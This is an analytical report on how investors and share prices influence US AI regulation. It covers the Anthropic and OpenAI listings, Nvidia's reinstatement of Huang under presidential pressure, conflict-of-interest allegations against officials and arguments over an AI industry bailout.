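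Anthropic then held the largest initial public offering on record, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). OpenAI filed a confidential draft prospectus in June but has put off its listing, according to *Die größten Börsengänge 2027*. OpenAI also lowered its latest fundraising target because investors were less interested than it had expected (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026). The operating loss figures come from Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times.

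| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Stock market listing | November 19, 2026 | Planned for the first half of 2027 |
| Latest fundraising | $81.3 billion from the public offering and $26 billion from a private sale | Seeking up to $20 billion, down from $30 billion |
| Valuation | $1.27 trillion at the first day's close | $1.25 trillion sought, down from at least $1.4 trillion |
| Operating loss in the latest quarter | $567 million | About $13.5 billion |

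Anthropic's valuation rises to $1.75 trillion if it includes shares the company has promised but not yet issued, which is why reports of its value differ so much.

The amount that companies have borrowed for data centres is much less certain. In a resolution, House Democrats put AI firms' debt at "trillions of dollars", much of it from private lenders, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*. But they also complain that the financing terms of many data centres are not public, so outsiders can't easily check the total. Some of the borrowing goes through special-purpose vehicles, separate companies whose debts may not appear in the accounts of the technology company that uses the data centre.

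Anthropic has committed to spend about $900 billion on computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. Its chip and data centre suppliers, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, also led the $26 billion private purchase of its shares, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026). These suppliers are therefore partly financing their own customer, and trouble at one of these companies could spread quickly to the others.

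### What investors want from regulation

Venture capital firms profit directly if frontier developers grow. Exame reports that Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia Capital and Founders Fund are likely to join OpenAI's new funding round. Andreessen Horowitz is also a main funder of Leading the Future, a super PAC network that wants federal law to override state AI laws. Venture firms also own parts of many start-ups, which gives them a further reason to resist rules with high fixed costs.

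But investors are on both sides of the main disputes. Google and Amazon are among the largest shareholders of Anthropic, which finances the network opposing Leading the Future. Nvidia bought Anthropic shares in November even though the two companies disagree about selling chips to China. Amazon's report to officials led the government to force Anthropic's newest models offline in June, even though this could not have helped Amazon's investment.

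The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for mandatory incident reports, liability rules and government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, according to Lau and colleagues. A long-term investor could well agree, because a published procedure is easier to plan for than a letter that removes a company's products overnight. But the group represents business leaders in general, and shareholders in AI developers may disagree.

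Shareholders have not punished Anthropic for asking for regulation. In early December, just after Amodei published his plan to let the government block training runs, the company's shares were 52% above their offer price. But investors may have doubted that Congress would pass the plan.

### Officials who cited the economy

On November 24, 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, warned that a "reversal" in AI investment could cause a recession, Weigel reported. Seventeen days later, Trump signed the executive order against state AI laws. The administration had supported overriding those laws since the summer, so the warning doesn't explain its position, though the timing is suggestive. Sacks may have been right about the recession, but he also had money at stake. According to the House resolution, he was invested in at least 449 companies with ties to AI while he worked at the White House.

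Trump sees AI as driving the stock market, according to AP. He rejected the September 2026 calls to slow AI development partly on the general economic ground that strong regulation would bankrupt the industry.

His concern for share prices extends beyond AI. Business Standard reports that the market has shaped his decisions on tariffs and the war with Iran, and that he treats it as the ultimate validation of his leadership. AI companies benefit from this concern more than most because they now account for so much of the market.

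### The pressure to reinstate Huang

Nvidia's board took Jensen Huang back 11 days after he resigned. "I convinced them," Trump told CNBC (Gioino, 2026, *'Totally involved'*). When the interviewer asked whether the market's fall had influenced him, Trump answered, "Probably so, but the bigger impact was the long term."

Presidents rarely say openly that share prices affected a decision, but the actions of Trump's advisers also fit that explanation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had called for a "dramatic shake-up" at Nvidia the week before, yet he helped persuade the directors to take Huang back. On the day of the announcement, Nvidia's shares rose 34% and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose 4.7%. CBS News' *Trump owned millions in Nvidia stock as he pressed chip giant* reports that Trump then cited the market's response as proof that the decision was right. Tom's Hardware's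 *Trump pressured Nvidia to bring Jensen back* quotes him saying that Nvidia was "taking the whole market" up with it.

Trump had other reasons too. He told CNBC he feared that a Chinese company might hire Huang, who had advised the White House on AI and donated to the president's ballroom project. He was also annoyed that Nvidia had lost its founder over extramarital affairs. It is not possible to say how hard he would have pushed if the shares had held steady.

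Huang's departure was only one cause of the slide in AI shares. Investors had already begun to doubt that the spending would pay off soon, and the US central bank was raising interest rates. The day after Nvidia reinstated him, its shares were still worth about a third less than at the end of September, based on the values CBS News gives for one holding. Townhall put the value lost to the scandal at $500 billion, half the figure Lau and colleagues give for Nvidia.

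The episode is good evidence that a fall in the market can influence a president, but he changed only a company's choice of chief executive. Chip rules became stricter over the same two weeks. The Commerce Department issued its rule on overseas data centres while Nvidia's shares were falling, and acted against Megaspeed on the day Huang returned. If the administration had set export policy by the share price, it would have waited.

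### Officials who own the shares

Officials may also protect a company because they own part of it. Trump held between $12.5 million and $58 million of Nvidia shares at the end of 2025, up from at most $1.3 million a year earlier. CBS News estimates that his shares gained between $1.3 million and $14.8 million on the day Huang returned. The range is wide because the filings don't give a current total. For the same reason, Outlook India's "A Huge Corruption Scandal" concludes that the latest filing can't confirm Senator Elizabeth Warren's statement that Trump "still owns tens of millions of dollars" of the stock.

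The White House says outside managers run his portfolio with computer models that copy market indexes, and Gioino reports that the disclosures contain no evidence that he directed the trades. Even the highest estimate is about 1% of his wealth, which Forbes puts at more than $6 billion, so personal gain seems a weaker motive than his general interest in the market.

A president who knows what he owns has a conflict of interest even if other people manage his assets, because he can raise the value of those assets without speaking to the managers. Federal conflict-of-interest law bars most government employees from taking part in decisions that enrich them, but exempts the president, the vice president and members of Congress. Richard Painter, who was the chief ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, wants to end the exemption.

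The allegations against Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick are more specific. He ran the Wall Street firm Cantor Fitzgerald until he joined the government in February 2025, and then transferred his ownership to trusts for his adult children. On November 17, 2026, House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to his son Brandon, the firm's chairman, to ask whether Howard Lutnick had kept Megaspeed off the Entity List to protect the value of Cantor's Nvidia shares. The firm cut its Nvidia holding by about 49% while officials were investigating Alice Huang.

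The letter contains questions and demands for documents, but no findings. One of its figures also looks wrong. It cites a report that Cantor held more than 3.5 million Nvidia shares, worth over $1.3 billion, when the Senate confirmed Lutnick. That implies a price of about $370 a share, but the shares cost only about $228 at the end of September 2026.

Cantor says in its defence that it has "no material proprietary position" in Nvidia, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Export Decision Reportedly Draws Democrats’ Question*. The firm says it held the shares mainly because of equity swaps. In a swap, Cantor promises to pay a client whatever a share gains, and buys the share itself to cover that promise. If the price falls, the client bears the loss. If this is accurate, Cantor had little to gain from propping up Nvidia's share price, and it sold shares because clients ended their swaps.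 The documents the Democrats requested could settle the point. Lutnick's own disclosures mention no Nvidia shares.

Cantor's work for data centre companies is a more serious conflict of interest. Swanson, Krolik and Mozur report in *Nvidia row* that in 2026 the firm acted as a sales agent for a share offering of up to $1 billion by Bitdeer, a Singaporean company. Bitdeer will run a data centre in Malaysia that is intended to supply a Chinese technology giant with computing power from Nvidia's best chips. At the time, Lutnick was drafting rules that would affect this kind of business, and he favoured a milder version than the administration's China hawks did. *Nvidia row* also says that such deals are a tiny part of Cantor's business and that there is no evidence they influenced him. Trump has instead attributed the delay over Megaspeed to Lutnick's fear of a "blowup with China".

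Lutnick is due before the Senate Banking Committee on December 17, and the committee has authorised a subpoena in case he doesn't appear, according to NPR's *Sen. Van Hollen on Nvidia scandal* (2026). Senator Chris Van Hollen says all the evidence indicates that Lutnick knew what was happening and did nothing, but no inquiry has yet reached that conclusion.

### The argument over a bailout

If AI companies became so important that the government had to rescue them, their investors could take risks at the public's expense. On October 29, 2026, Representatives Maxine Waters and Greg Casar and 11 other House Democrats introduced a resolution opposing such rescues, including emergency lending, capital injections and payoffs for executives. It calls for helping workers and retirees instead. Senator Adam Schiff planned a similar Senate resolution. *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism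 on AI Bailouts* (2026), published by the conservative site Townhall, urges Republicans to adopt the same position, because investors who expect no rescue will examine their investments more carefully.

The House resolution is not binding, and Congress would find it hard to keep such a promise in a crash. In September 2008 the House voted down a bank rescue, share prices plunged the same day, and four days later the House passed a revised version. Still, politicians who feared the AI industry's investors would be unlikely to campaign against rescuing them.

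OpenAI has offered the government a 5% stake, and the administration considered the offer. Townhall makes a good objection that a government is less likely to let a business fail if it owns part of it. It would also be less likely to order that business to withdraw a product.

In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer argue that a government rescue of the AI industry has already begun. They borrow law professor Cheryl Block's idea of a "covert" bailout, in which the government helps struggling companies through looser rules or tax relief instead of cash. Their examples include a Senate-approved bill that would ease the construction of data centres, and the Securities and Exchange Commission's signal that it would exempt some data centre debt from key requirements. They also point to November 12, when the White House asked agencies to limit liability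 for cybersecurity incidents as investors were leaving AI stocks.

The exemption for debt is the most worrying of these, because it could let risky loans spread through the financial system unnoticed. But the timing only weakly supports the idea of a rescue. The exemption dates from the summer, before the slide, and the White House made its request on the day Huang resigned, so officials must have prepared it before the worst of the losses. An administration that had favoured light regulation all along would probably have done the same in a rising market.

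The House has also shown some willingness to impose costs on the AI boom. In September it voted 417 to 3 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which aims to make large data centres pay the full cost of supplying them with electricity, according to Financial Express' *Trump's 'next oil' boom targeted in new US bill*. The bill does less than the vote suggests, because it only requires state regulators to consider such a rule, and Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI had already promised in March to pay these costs.

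### Investors and developers compared

Developers and their trade groups have influenced the details of regulation more than investors have. They obtained the longer reporting deadlines and lower penalties in California, and helped choose the conditions for selling chips to China. A falling share price can make officials reluctant to regulate at all, but it doesn't show them which clause to change. So far the evidence of such reluctance consists of general remarks by Trump and Sacks, rather than a case where officials dropped a particular rule to protect the market.

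When what developers wanted conflicted with the president's view of the economy, as with the September calls for a slower pace, the developers lost. Sacks, a venture capitalist, probably stopped the May executive order, but by phoning the president rather than through market pressure.

Anthropic's listing may strengthen the market's influence. When the Commerce Department took the company's models offline in June, private investors had recently valued it at $965 billion, but it had no public share price to fall. A similar order now would affect the share price within minutes, and the president watches the market closely. Amodei promised on the day of the listing that Anthropic would not "bend to either business or political pressure". He has not given up much revenue for safety since then, so his new shareholders' tolerance for such decisions is largely untested.

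Investors can also restrain a developer directly by refusing to fund it. OpenAI cut its fundraising target by a third because investors were reluctant, and a company that loses billions of dollars a quarter may eventually have to train less. No American statute has yet forced a developer to train less. But the investors were worried about OpenAI's losses, not the dangers of its models, and they would presumably fund faster development if they expected it to be profitable.
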